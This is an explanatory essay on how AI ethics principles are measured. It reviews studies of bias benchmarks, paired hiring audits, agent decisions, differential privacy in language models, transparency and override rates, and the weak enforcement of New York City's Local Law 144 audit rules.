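Developers mostly rely on benchmarks to test for bias. These are standard tests that they can run on any model. One of them, BBQ, asks questions that the given facts can't answer, such as whether a girl or a boy is better at maths, and counts how often the model gives a stereotyped answer. Anthropic and Google have both described a lower BBQ score as progress on bias.

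In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) call such benchmarks "trick tests" and check whether one of them predicts bias in more realistic tasks. The short test gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "nurse is", for each of 40 occupations and recorded how likely the next word was to be male ("he", "boy") or female ("she", "girl"). For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have the occupation, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for people learning English. The researchers generated at least 30 texts per occupation for each task and counted how many were about males.

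They scored every task in three ways. Neutrality is the average distance from an even split, skew is the average lean towards males, and stereotype is the average lean towards whichever gender is more common in the occupation. Two hypothetical models show how these measures differ.

| | Male share, carpenter | Male share, nurse | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
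| Model Y | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Lum and colleagues then ranked seven models (three versions of Meta's Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM) by each score. A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Short test compared with | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
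| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation between the short tests and the realistic tasks is 0.12, and the short test did not pick the same least biased model as the realistic task in any of the nine comparisons. The realistic tasks barely predicted one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18 across all nine models that did them, which included GPT-4 and Mixtral. So bias in one realistic task doesn't necessarily predict bias in another. For example, a teacher who wants balanced English exercises would learn little from a test on bedtime stories.

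With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Lum and colleagues also, oddly, treated the most negative skew as the least biased, so a model that wrote only about women would have ranked as the least biased. The models are now outdated, since developers have replaced all of them several times.

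### Newer models, same disagreement

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten later models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. BBQ and one similar test had become almost useless for comparing the models, which nearly always answered "unknown" or "equal". The rankings from the other eight tests agreed no more than random rankings would. Their Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.07, while random rankings would have averaged 0.12.

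The tests gave conflicting results on which gender the models favoured. When forced to choose between two equal candidates, most models leaned towards women. When they described people freely or decided whom a pronoun referred to, they leaned towards male stereotypes. Results for social class were similarly split. Models chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 forced hiring decisions, but their free descriptions were still mildly stereotypical. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped out of the ranking because it refused to choose between male and female candidates, although refusing may have been the right answer.

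Guey and colleagues added six weaker models to check whether the original models were too alike to rank. Some tests became more reliable, meaning that two halves of the same test ranked the models more similarly, but agreement between different tests did not improve. This suggests a construct validity problem, in which tests meant to measure gender bias each measure something different. The evidence is limited because each test had only 12 to 40 questions and the researchers had rebuilt the tests themselves.

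Their claim that eight tests detect bias is also weaker than it sounds, because they averaged the absolute value of each model's score, and that average would be above zero even if the scores were pure noise. The five tests whose direction stayed the same in at least 95% of resamples provide better evidence.

A model may also encode a stereotype that doesn't affect its decisions. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, asked eight models to guess the social status of people with various Chilean surnames, then to score applications that differed only in the surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash put the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet scored the applications almost identically. In five of the eight models, the gap in scores was demonstrably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. The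 strength of the association did not reliably predict the gap (r = 0.20, p = 0.63), although a relationship would have been hard to detect with so few models and such small gaps.

### A paired-application audit, step by step

An auditor concerned with hiring can test it directly with a paired-application audit, submitting applications that match in everything except the signs of a trait. Economists have long tested employers this way. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district.

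1. They removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and mentions of family or ethnicity from each CV and interview transcript.
2. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by inserting a name and pronouns that signal the group. They picked the college at random from three similar universities.
3. They asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, to check that the signals worked. In most cases the answers matched more than 90% of the time.
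4. They asked each model to summarise the candidate and recommend for or against hiring on a scale from 1 to 5.
5. They compared average scores between groups, allowing for the fact that eight versions of one application are not eight independent people.
6. With one model, GPT-3.5, they repeated the test using reworded instructions, CVs alone, and the name of a mostly white district in West Virginia.

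All eight models, which date from 2024 or earlier, scored women moderately higher than men. They generally scored Asian, Black and Hispanic candidates above white ones, though the gaps varied. The pattern held in the repeat tests.

Unlike an impact ratio, the pairs separate the model's response to race or gender from real differences between applicants. Gaebler and colleagues first calculated impact ratios for GPT-3.5 on the original applications. Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white ones if only a score of 5 counted as success, and worse if a 4 was enough. Those ratios couldn't show whether the model or the applicant pool caused the differences.

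But a paired audit detects only the effects of the signals it changes. If a screening tool deleted names before scoring, the audit would find nothing, though the model might still respond to a job or a way of speaking that is more common in one group. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns, the impact ratios changed little, and a simple program could still predict race and gender from what remained. As far as Gaebler and colleagues knew, the district didn't use such software, so the study also doesn't include recruiters or real hiring outcomes.

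Results from one audit may not hold for the next model or country. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models on 24,024 pairs each and found that the direction of racial and gender bias had reversed between model generations. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) points out that fairness categories designed for Western countries are an imperfect fit for India, where caste matters. It also cites an audit in which the effects of ties and of a preference for candidates listed in a certain position were comparable to the demographic effects. An auditor who asks a model to choose between two candidates should therefore present each pair in both orders.

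Automation could make it affordable to repeat bias tests often. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write the matched CVs. Most of the team work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, which has an interest in cheap audits. In their demonstration, changes in scores and shortlists stayed within tolerance, but measures of ranking gave borderline results. One borderline result came from the neutral baseline, which had no demographic signal, so some of the thresholds may raise false alarms.

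### Everyday decisions by AI agents

Hiring has a favourable outcome, but AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, make many choices where neither option is clearly better. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for stereotypes in such choices in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They paired each of 268 activities from the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their days, separately with race, gender identity and political ideology, making 804 pairings. For each pairing, GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable options, then chose between them while playing 20 invented people from each group. If the groups' choices did not differ significantly, it could write another scenario, up to three in total. Two researchers removed scenarios that revealed the trait being tested.

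The method searched for gaps and produced 506 cases, so that number doesn't show how common gaps are. But luck can't explain most of the cases. If no pairing had a real gap, three attempts at the 5% level would have produced at most about 115. The groups also mostly kept the same order when the researchers ran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max.

In one scenario, a person with a spreading rash can book a clinic through an app or call a smaller one nearby. GPT-5.4 used the app for 18 of the 20 Asian characters and none of the 20 Native American ones. It had only a quarter of very conservative characters complete the census online, compared with all of the others. In almost half of the cases, it made the same choice for all 20 members of at least one group. Any one of these choices may be harmless, but Alexander and colleagues warn that an agent that always phones for some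 users would leave them with fewer written records if they later sought a refund or complained.

The researchers showed 500 American adults pairs drawn from the 306 cases and asked which case in each pair deserved review first. Across 8,010 choices, the size of the gap predicted priority only for political ideology (r = 0.26). The correlations for race and gender identity were 0.04 and 0.06.

| Choice | Trait | Largest gap between groups | Priority out of 306 |
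|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with rival applicants before an interview, or sit apart | Race | 65 points | 1 |
| Speak to a stranger at the door, or set off a siren | Gender identity | 65 points | 29 |
| Organise chores with a shared system, or on paper | Political ideology | 100 points | 80 |
| Visit the tent at a fishing tournament, or go to the dock | Race | 65 points | 278 |

People gave higher priority to cases with high stakes and to cases where everyone in a group had made the same choice. But they agreed with one another on only 52.9% of repeated pairs, barely better than chance, and this much noise weakens any correlation. Some also accepted a gap because it matched their own stereotypes, such as the idea that women would naturally choose the siren. The study is good evidence that the size of a gap doesn't determine how much it matters, but weaker evidence that a crowd's ranking should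 be used to decide this.

### General tests as early warnings

Defenders of general tests can reply that they never meant the tests to certify a model as fair. A short test takes few resources, so a developer can run it on every new version before anyone knows how customers will use it, whereas nobody could audit every use in advance. Lum and colleagues agree that benchmarks remain useful. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) offers some direct support. It applied the same metrics to models before and after prompting and found that biases could carry over into tasks. This suggests that some earlier studies missed a link because they compared mismatched measures. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the wider evidence as mixed.

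A failed bias test is useful because it gives the developer a reason to look closer, but a pass is much less informative. The models that answered the BBQ bias test almost perfectly still showed a strong bias in one direction when another test made them choose whom to hire.

An employer who wanted to rely on a general test for CV screening would need several kinds of evidence that it transfers. Someone would have to run both the test and a paired audit of the actual screening set-up on the same models, and find that they agree on the direction and size of bias. This comparison would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, far more than the seven to ten in the comparisons by Lum, Guey and Abdullah X. The test would also need enough questions. Guey and colleagues estimate that ranking similar models reliably would take about 38 questions instead of 12 in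 their hiring test, and 248 instead of 40 in their test of free descriptions. The most persuasive evidence would be an experiment in which a developer retrained a model to improve its test score and the gap in CV screening also shrank.

A test that meets only a lower standard can still be useful for flagging biased models. Suppose 10 of 40 models have a serious gap in CV screening, and a test flags nine of those and eight of the other 30. The test would rank the models badly, but only one of the 23 that passed would have a serious gap, compared with one in four before testing. Rank correlations don't show this, so researchers would also have to report how many biased models pass a test, and check again when a new generation of models arrives.

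## Whether privacy, transparency, accountability and autonomy can be measured

Researchers have proposed far more measures of fairness than of any other principle. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers and sorted them by principle and by the part of the system each one assesses. Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. Seven other principles, including responsibility and autonomy, share about 10%.

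Most of the measures concern the software. More than half assess the model and 42.6% assess its output, while 25.4% assess how users interact with the output and 16.2% assess the data. Some measures cover more than one part. Most privacy measures, however, assess the data, and every autonomy measure assesses how users interact with the output. The review covers academic papers published up to 2023, so it shows what computer scientists have proposed, not what auditors use.

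### Privacy as a limit on what a result reveals

The leading mathematical measure of privacy is differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. An old survey technique shows how it works. Suppose an employer asks staff whether they have ever faked a sick day. Each person secretly flips a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails.

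Someone who has faked a sick day says "yes" 75% of the time, and someone who hasn't says "yes" 25% of the time, so no single answer proves whether that person faked one. The employer can still estimate p, the share of staff who have. If 40% of staff say "yes", then 0.25 + 0.5p = 0.40, so the estimate is 30%.

The parameter epsilon (ε) measures how strong the protection is. A method satisfies ε-differential privacy if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. In the survey the factor is 75 ÷ 25 = 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but needs more noise, which makes the results less accurate.

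The factor also limits what an observer can infer. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 10% chance that an employee has faked a sick day, and then sees that employee's answer.

| ε | Largest factor | Highest chance the manager could infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 1.1 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% |

The definition doesn't determine which row is acceptable. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Benthall and Cummings, 2024) reports that early theorists suggested ε values such as 0.1 or 0.01, while practitioners now prefer 1 to 8. Apple faced a backlash when people suspected it of using 42. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describes 1 or less as a conservative value that usually gives strong protection, but calls the choice of ε an open question.

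An auditor also has to ask how often an organisation has used the same data, because the ε values add up. Ten analyses with an ε of 0.1 can have a combined ε of 1. If the employer repeated the survey ten times with fresh coin flips, the combined ε could reach 11, and anyone who compared a person's ten answers could usually work out the true one.

Many systems use a looser version with a second parameter, delta (δ), which lets the guarantee fail in rare cases. Near and Darais warn that δ must be tiny. In a database of 10,000 people, a method that published one random person's complete record could satisfy the looser version if δ were above 0.0001.

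Differential privacy doesn't protect the raw data an organisation holds, so a breach can expose that data despite the guarantee. It also doesn't stop people from drawing conclusions about someone from general facts. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can charge a smoker more whether or not that smoker took part.

### What the guarantee covers in a language model

An auditor can learn little from ε without knowing what it applies to, as VaultGemma, a small language model from Google, shows. Google trained it with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). In *VaultGemma*, the post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that it essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. The guarantee therefore protects a phone number that appears on one web page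 much better than one that appears on 50. Even five copies raise the effective ε to roughly 10, which allows them to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in a technical report also titled *VaultGemma*, tested whether the model had memorised its training data. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each of about a million passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation.

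In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma, which Google trained with differential privacy, on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in a large public collection of text. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.7% for a model of similar size that Meta had trained without differential privacy. The researchers couldn't inspect Google's training data, but in one case VaultGemma completed a long, random-looking code that it was very unlikely to have produced by chance.

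The two results don't contradict each other, because Google's guarantee applies to each copy of a repeated sequence separately. But someone who knew only that ε was 2 and that Google had found no memorisation would probably not expect the second result. The protection also greatly reduced performance. VaultGemma scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 40% for a Google model of the same size without differential privacy.

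### Privacy as an appropriate flow of information

A low ε can't show whether information should flow at all. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum addresses that question with contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as appropriate information flow. The norms of a setting, such as medicine or education, determine which flows are appropriate. Benthall and Cummings divide such a norm into five parts, using a medical referral as an example.

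| Part of the norm | In a referral |
|---|---|
| Sender | The patient's family doctor |
| Receiver | A specialist |
| Subject | The patient |
| Type of information | The medical record |
| Condition for sending it | The patient has asked for a referral |

If the doctor sends the same record to the patient's employer, the flow breaches the norm. Blocking a flow can also violate privacy on this theory, for example if patients could not tell their doctors about their health.

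The two approaches can disagree in either direction. The specialist receives the full record with no noise, so differential privacy offers no protection, yet the flow is appropriate. If a hospital sold an insurer statistics on illness by neighbourhood, with an ε of 0.1, the insurer would learn almost nothing from any one patient's record, but it could raise premiums for the whole neighbourhood. Patients who described their symptoms to get treatment could reasonably object.

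Software can check whether some norms are followed once people have written them down. *PIMENTO* (2026) describes a system that turns written norms into database queries that control what each person may see. An auditor could also count how many of an organisation's data transfers break a written norm. But Benthall and Cummings point out that experts must do considerable work to identify the norms in each new setting. Some data flows may have no norm at all, and *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) notes that there may then be no answer to whether they are appropriate.

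Contextual integrity also doesn't fit trained models well, because it assumes one subject and one piece of information, whereas a model may draw on data about millions of people. Benthall and Cummings propose adding a sixth part to each norm for technical properties, such as the amount of noise. A norm could then specify who may receive a set of statistics and the ε those statistics must satisfy. Many people don't yet understand differential privacy well enough to have settled expectations about it.

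### Transparency and the faithful explanation

Transparency measures often test fidelity, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does. One way to measure fidelity is to mask the inputs that the explanation lists as important and see how much worse the model performs. Suppose a bank's model predicts repayment correctly for 85% of applicants, and an explanation lists time at the current address and existing debt as the main inputs. If accuracy drops to 65% when those two inputs are masked, but only to 83% when two others are masked, the explanation has probably identified the right ones.

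Other measures assess how simple an explanation is. Simpler explanations are usually less complete, meaning that they keep a smaller share of the full explanation.

| Reason, in order of importance | Points lost | Completeness if the list stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a year at current address | 30 | 60% |
| Existing debt | 12 | 84% |
| Low income | 5 | 94% |
| New bank account | 2 | 98% |
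| No landline | 1 | 100% |

*Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) lists this unavoidable loss of information among the constraints on audits. Researchers may say that a good explanation should be "sparse", but Rismani and colleagues found that such criteria leave practitioners to decide how much detail is enough.

The first two reasons make a short explanation that is faithful to the model and 84% complete. Suppose, though, that the applicant has lived at the same address for six years and the bank has mixed up two people's files. The explanation is still faithful, because the model did use the wrong figure. The applicant can contest the decision only if the letter gives the figure the bank recorded and names who can correct it. A fidelity score also doesn't measure whether a recent move is a good reason to refuse a loan.

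Testing whether an explanation helps people requires studying people. Yet only 54 of the 167 transparency measures in the review concern users' interaction with the output, and some of these just ask users how well they think they understand the system. Such answers can be unreliable. In Verheyden and colleagues' test of a hiring dashboard, participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood it.

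That dashboard displayed group metrics and did not explain individual decisions, so it provides only indirect evidence about explanations. A more direct study would plant an error in each participant's file, such as a wrong address, give a random half of the participants an explanation, and count how many in each half found the error and got it corrected. If 20% succeeded without the explanation and 22% with it, the explanation would do little to help people contest decisions, even if its fidelity were high.

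### Accountability and what paperwork leaves out

Paperwork is the easiest evidence of accountability to count. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) lists steps for responsible development, such as documenting every component, getting an ethics committee's approval, giving people a way to report harm and ensuring human control. An auditor could report that a company has completed 19 of 20 steps, or that 98% of its decisions have a named reviewer in the log.

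Such records are useful because nobody can investigate a decision that left no record, such as the unexplained shortlists at Barcelona's employment agency. But a company can have complete records and still give a wrongly rejected person no way to get the decision corrected. Its complaints form may go to an employee who can apologise but can't reopen a case, and the reviewer named in the log may have had no authority to reject the software's recommendation.

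Documents may also omit how people reached a decision. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, draws on studies of laboratories which found that scientific reports tend to give a tidied-up account of the choices made. Later interviews can miss which alternatives developers considered and what decided between them. Wu spent three months observing an AI lab at a non-profit foundation, and proposes that auditors keep a similar record of development as it happens. This would capture more than a checklist, but a company would have to let an observer into its meetings.

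Sometimes the organisation that has to answer for a system doesn't know how it works. The vendor of Barcelona's search platform withheld its matching and ranking rules from both the agency and the auditor, along with the results of any fairness tests it had run. The agency could keep a perfect log of its searches and still be unable to tell a candidate why the platform had ranked them low. The audit did not assess redress separately, because its funding restricted it to bias and fairness. (*Applied and Filtered* includes "Responsibility and Redress" and "Autonomy and Human Agency" in the list of risks it started from.)

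Appeal figures are closer to what matters but hard to interpret. Suppose a benefits office rejects 10,000 claims, 200 people appeal and reviewers change ten decisions. The 5% success rate might mean the office rarely makes mistakes or that reviewers rarely disagree with the software. The other 9,800 people may have accepted the decision or not known they could appeal. If 5% of all 10,000 rejections were wrong, appeals would have corrected only ten of 500 mistakes.

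To tell these possibilities apart, an auditor has to find out who received each complaint, what that person had the power to change, and whether the office then corrected the same mistake for people who hadn't complained. In Amsterdam's welfare pilot, for example, the alderman stopped the model, which showed that he had the power to do so. A count of the project's documents and approvals would not have revealed this. Mökander and Floridi warn that even when an audit finds a flaw, an imbalance of power may prevent anyone from correcting it.

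### Autonomy and the override rate

An auditor who wants to know whether people still make their own decisions can start with the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that people reject. Rismani and colleagues describe the acceptance rate, the share that people follow, as a sign of possible undue influence or over-reliance. But a low override rate can also mean that the advice is good. In an invented example, two offices use software that recommends approving or refusing claims, and staff in both override 5% of its recommendations.

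| | Office X | Office Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong ones that staff override | 45 | 10 |
| Right ones that staff override | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions after staff review | 10 | 230 |

In office X, staff catch nearly all the mistakes. Staff in office Y miss most of them and get 230 decisions wrong, more than the 200 they would have got wrong by accepting every recommendation. A target for overrides wouldn't help, because if office Y's staff had to override 20% of recommendations, they might reject more of the right ones.

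The table requires someone to know which recommendations were wrong. An auditor could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's advice, though the staff can be wrong too. Another benchmark is random selection among people with similar scores, which Obermeyer and colleagues compared with doctors' choices.

Researchers can measure influence more directly by comparing people's decisions with and without the software. Suppose caseworkers open an investigation when they think the risk of an error is above 60%, but lower that threshold to 40% when they can see a score. The score has changed their behaviour. To call that change undue deference, an auditor would also have to show that the lower threshold was a mistake or that the caseworkers didn't feel free to disagree. They might have to justify every override in writing, or have only two minutes per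 case. An auditor can look for such pressures by interviewing caseworkers and reading their work rules. Questionnaires about how much control people feel they have are less reliable, because people can feel in control while accepting nearly everything the software suggests.

Override rates also leave out the people the decisions affect. An applicant's autonomy depends on whether they can refuse an automated assessment without losing their chance at the job. If few applicants opt out, they may be happy with the software, or they may fear that an employer would hold a refusal against them.

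### Which principles suit measurement

The number of measures for a value does not reliably show how well people can measure it. The review found 84 measures of trust, but people's reports of their own trust are hard to connect to any particular harm. It found only 17 measures of sustainability, but 15 of them assess the full system, since researchers can add up the energy used at each stage.

Privacy is easiest to measure when the concern is how much a published result reveals about one person. Differential privacy defines that concern narrowly enough to prove a limit on what is revealed, and the limit holds whatever else an observer knows. But whether the information should be shared at all depends on norms, which people have to identify and sometimes argue about.

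The most useful measures of transparency and autonomy come from experiments. A researcher can give some people an explanation or a recommendation, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups do. Such experiments require more resources than calculating a fidelity score or an override rate, and they work best when someone knows the right answer in each case.

Accountability is the hardest of the four to measure, because much of it concerns what would happen if somebody objected. If nobody has challenged a decision, there is no record to show whether a challenge would succeed. An auditor can submit a test complaint, but one successful complaint doesn't show that the organisation would admit a serious and expensive mistake.

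Even a sound measure needs a criterion for judging its result, but only 213 of the 791 measures came with an explicit one, and most of those concerned fairness. Rismani and colleagues also found no studies tracing a measurement of a single component to harm that users experienced. Without such studies, an auditor can't assume that improving one component's score will protect the people the system affects.

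## Whether mandatory bias metrics protect people

A company that tests its own model can usually choose the measure and keep the result private. New York City's Local Law 144 lets the employers it covers do neither, so its record since July 2023 is the best available test of a mandatory bias metric.

The yearly impact ratios compare the share of each group that advances or, for tools that give scores, the share that scores above the median. Because the law sets no minimum ratio, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

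The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, disability or pregnancy. Industry lobbying contributed to that narrow list, according to interview research cited in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The ratios also cover only the tool's output, not whom the employer interviewed or hired. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) compares this to judging a finished dish by one ingredient. Eticas, the firm behind that paper, sells audits under the law as well as wider audits of the kind it carried out in Barcelona.

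### Most employers published nothing

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

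The missing reports don't prove that anyone broke the law, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring tool. The law applies to the one that gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each, but not to the one that gives the score 30% and the interview and test 35% each. Applicants can't see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

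Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers itself exempt or is hiding a bad result. Hiding a bad result can make financial sense. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published low ratio could help a plaintiff win a discrimination case worth much more.

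Some employers seem to have reasoned this way. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) concluded from 16 interviews that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Several auditors told them that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths mark. These accounts come from people who sell audits, but they are consistent with one case in which an employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories and did not answer when Wright and colleagues asked about it.

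Selective publication can make a market look much fairer than it is. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get poor results. If 40 of the 50 with good results publish them, but only five of the 50 with poor results do, 89% of the published audits will look good.

### What the published audits contain

Even so, many published audits contain unfavourable figures. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting 116 audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone.

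Wright and colleagues had found that only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8. The two results differ less than they seem to, because each audit contains many ratios. If each audit has 20 ratios, and each ratio has an independent 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about 38% of audits will contain at least one that does. The later collection was also much larger.

The audits are hard to compare, which weakens one of the main arguments for a standard metric. Under the law's definition, no ratio can exceed 1, because each group's rate is divided by the highest rate of any group. Yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. For 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not work out which job the tool was used for.

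Missing demographic data is a bigger problem, affecting at least 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selects half of group A and 45 of 100 known members of group B, so the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their group. If all 50 belonged to group B, its selection rate would be between 30% (45 ÷ 150), if the tool rejected them all, and 63% (95 ÷ 150), if it selected them all. The ratio would be between 0.6 and about 1.27.

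Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for every audit that published the necessary numbers. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this case is unlikely because it assigns every unknown applicant to whichever group is being examined. When they assumed that unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Under either assumption, a published ratio of 0.9 is uncertain.

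### How a disparity can disappear at the median

The measure for scored tools has a flaw that complete data would not fix. In a hypothetical example, an employer interviews everyone who scores 80 or more.

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 500 | 500 |
| 50 to 79 | 300 | 440 |
| 80 or more | 200 | 60 |

The median score is 50, and half of each group scores above it, so the audit correctly reports a ratio of 1.0 for scores. But the employer interviews 20% of group A and 6% of group B, a ratio of 0.3, so the audit is no guide to who gets an interview.

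Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, looked for this effect in a recruitment company's data on 77,460 candidates. The company had trained ten models that score people from 0 to 100 and used 50 as the cut-off. Filippi and colleagues, who worked for the audit firm Holistic AI, compared ratios at the median and at the cut-off for each model, by gender and by ethnicity. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, the two measures agreed about which groups fell below 0.8. These are the groups on which they disagreed.

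| Model and group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the actual cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

So using the median hid a low ratio in three comparisons and caused needless concern in one. The difference in the first row hardly matters in practice, since the two figures are almost the same, and the study gives no confidence intervals. The differences in the third and fourth rows are larger.

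Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the ratio over every possible cut-off, but it would also have missed the problem in models 3 and 5, where the averages are 0.83 and 0.84. The other is the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. This share was about 65% for both models, below the 80% standard they suggest, so it would have flagged them. When the real cut-off is known, they would measure the ratio at that cut-off instead. An auditor would need to get the cut-off from the employer, because the model's scores don't contain it.

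### Getting a good number without a fair tool

Gerchick and colleagues mention a risk that other researchers call "discrimination-hacking", after p-hacking, the practice of trying many statistical analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result. Someone who wants a good impact ratio under Local Law 144 can adjust at least four things.

Auditors may use artificial "test data" if there are too few real records, and 16% of the audit reports did. In one published case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores produce a ratio close to 1.0 in a large sample, whatever the real tool does, as with the random hiring tools that Narayanan describes. Another audit used test data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Both cases show that an audit can follow the required formula and contain no information about the tool, though the cause may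 have been inexperience rather than an intention to deceive.

Employers also have choices when they use real data. An employer may rely on records pooled from several companies that use the same software, even if few or none of them are its own. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about HireVue tools appear to share some underlying results. Pooling can hide a bad result for a single job, as it did at pymetrics.

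Pooling data can also let an auditor leave out a group. Suppose 30 of an employer's 1,000 applicants are Native American. They make up 3% of the data, so the auditor must calculate a ratio for them. If the employer pools its records with those of other companies, and 130 of the combined 10,000 applicants are Native American, their share falls to 1.3% and the auditor can use the 2% exemption to omit the ratio. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish the exemption for reasons like this, but one or two decisions could then swing the ratios for very small groups. Combining several years of the employer's own data would be a better remedy.

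The threshold gives a third opportunity. In model 3, the reported figure for candidates of two or more ethnicities would have been 0.852 if based on the median and 0.746 if based on the company's actual decisions. A company that knew both would have a reason to describe its software as a scoring tool, so that it could report the higher figure. The definition of a covered tool gives a fourth opportunity, since an employer that lowers the weight of a score below that of an interview may not need an audit at all.

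Nobody has shown how often employers exploit these choices on purpose. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they feared cherry-picking, and the law gives them few ways to prevent it. Lam and colleagues note that regulations leave auditors without agreed procedures, and in their own method for New York audits, the auditor checks tests the client has already run. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would limit audits to data from the past 12 months of hiring in New York. They would also have regulators randomly select a small share of audited systems and run them with the developer present, to check whether the submitted data match the real tool.

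### Waiting for complaints

The city has mostly waited for someone to complain. *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the public guide from DCWP, the enforcing agency, lists three grounds for a complaint: the employer had no audit, did not post a summary or did not give notice. A low ratio is not among the grounds, and an applicant who never learned that software scored their application is unlikely to complain.

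In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. In one case, staff told the caller to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (They work for DCI, a consultancy that performs audits under the law and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

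The agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. The companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so even a perfect check would have missed every employer that had published nothing.

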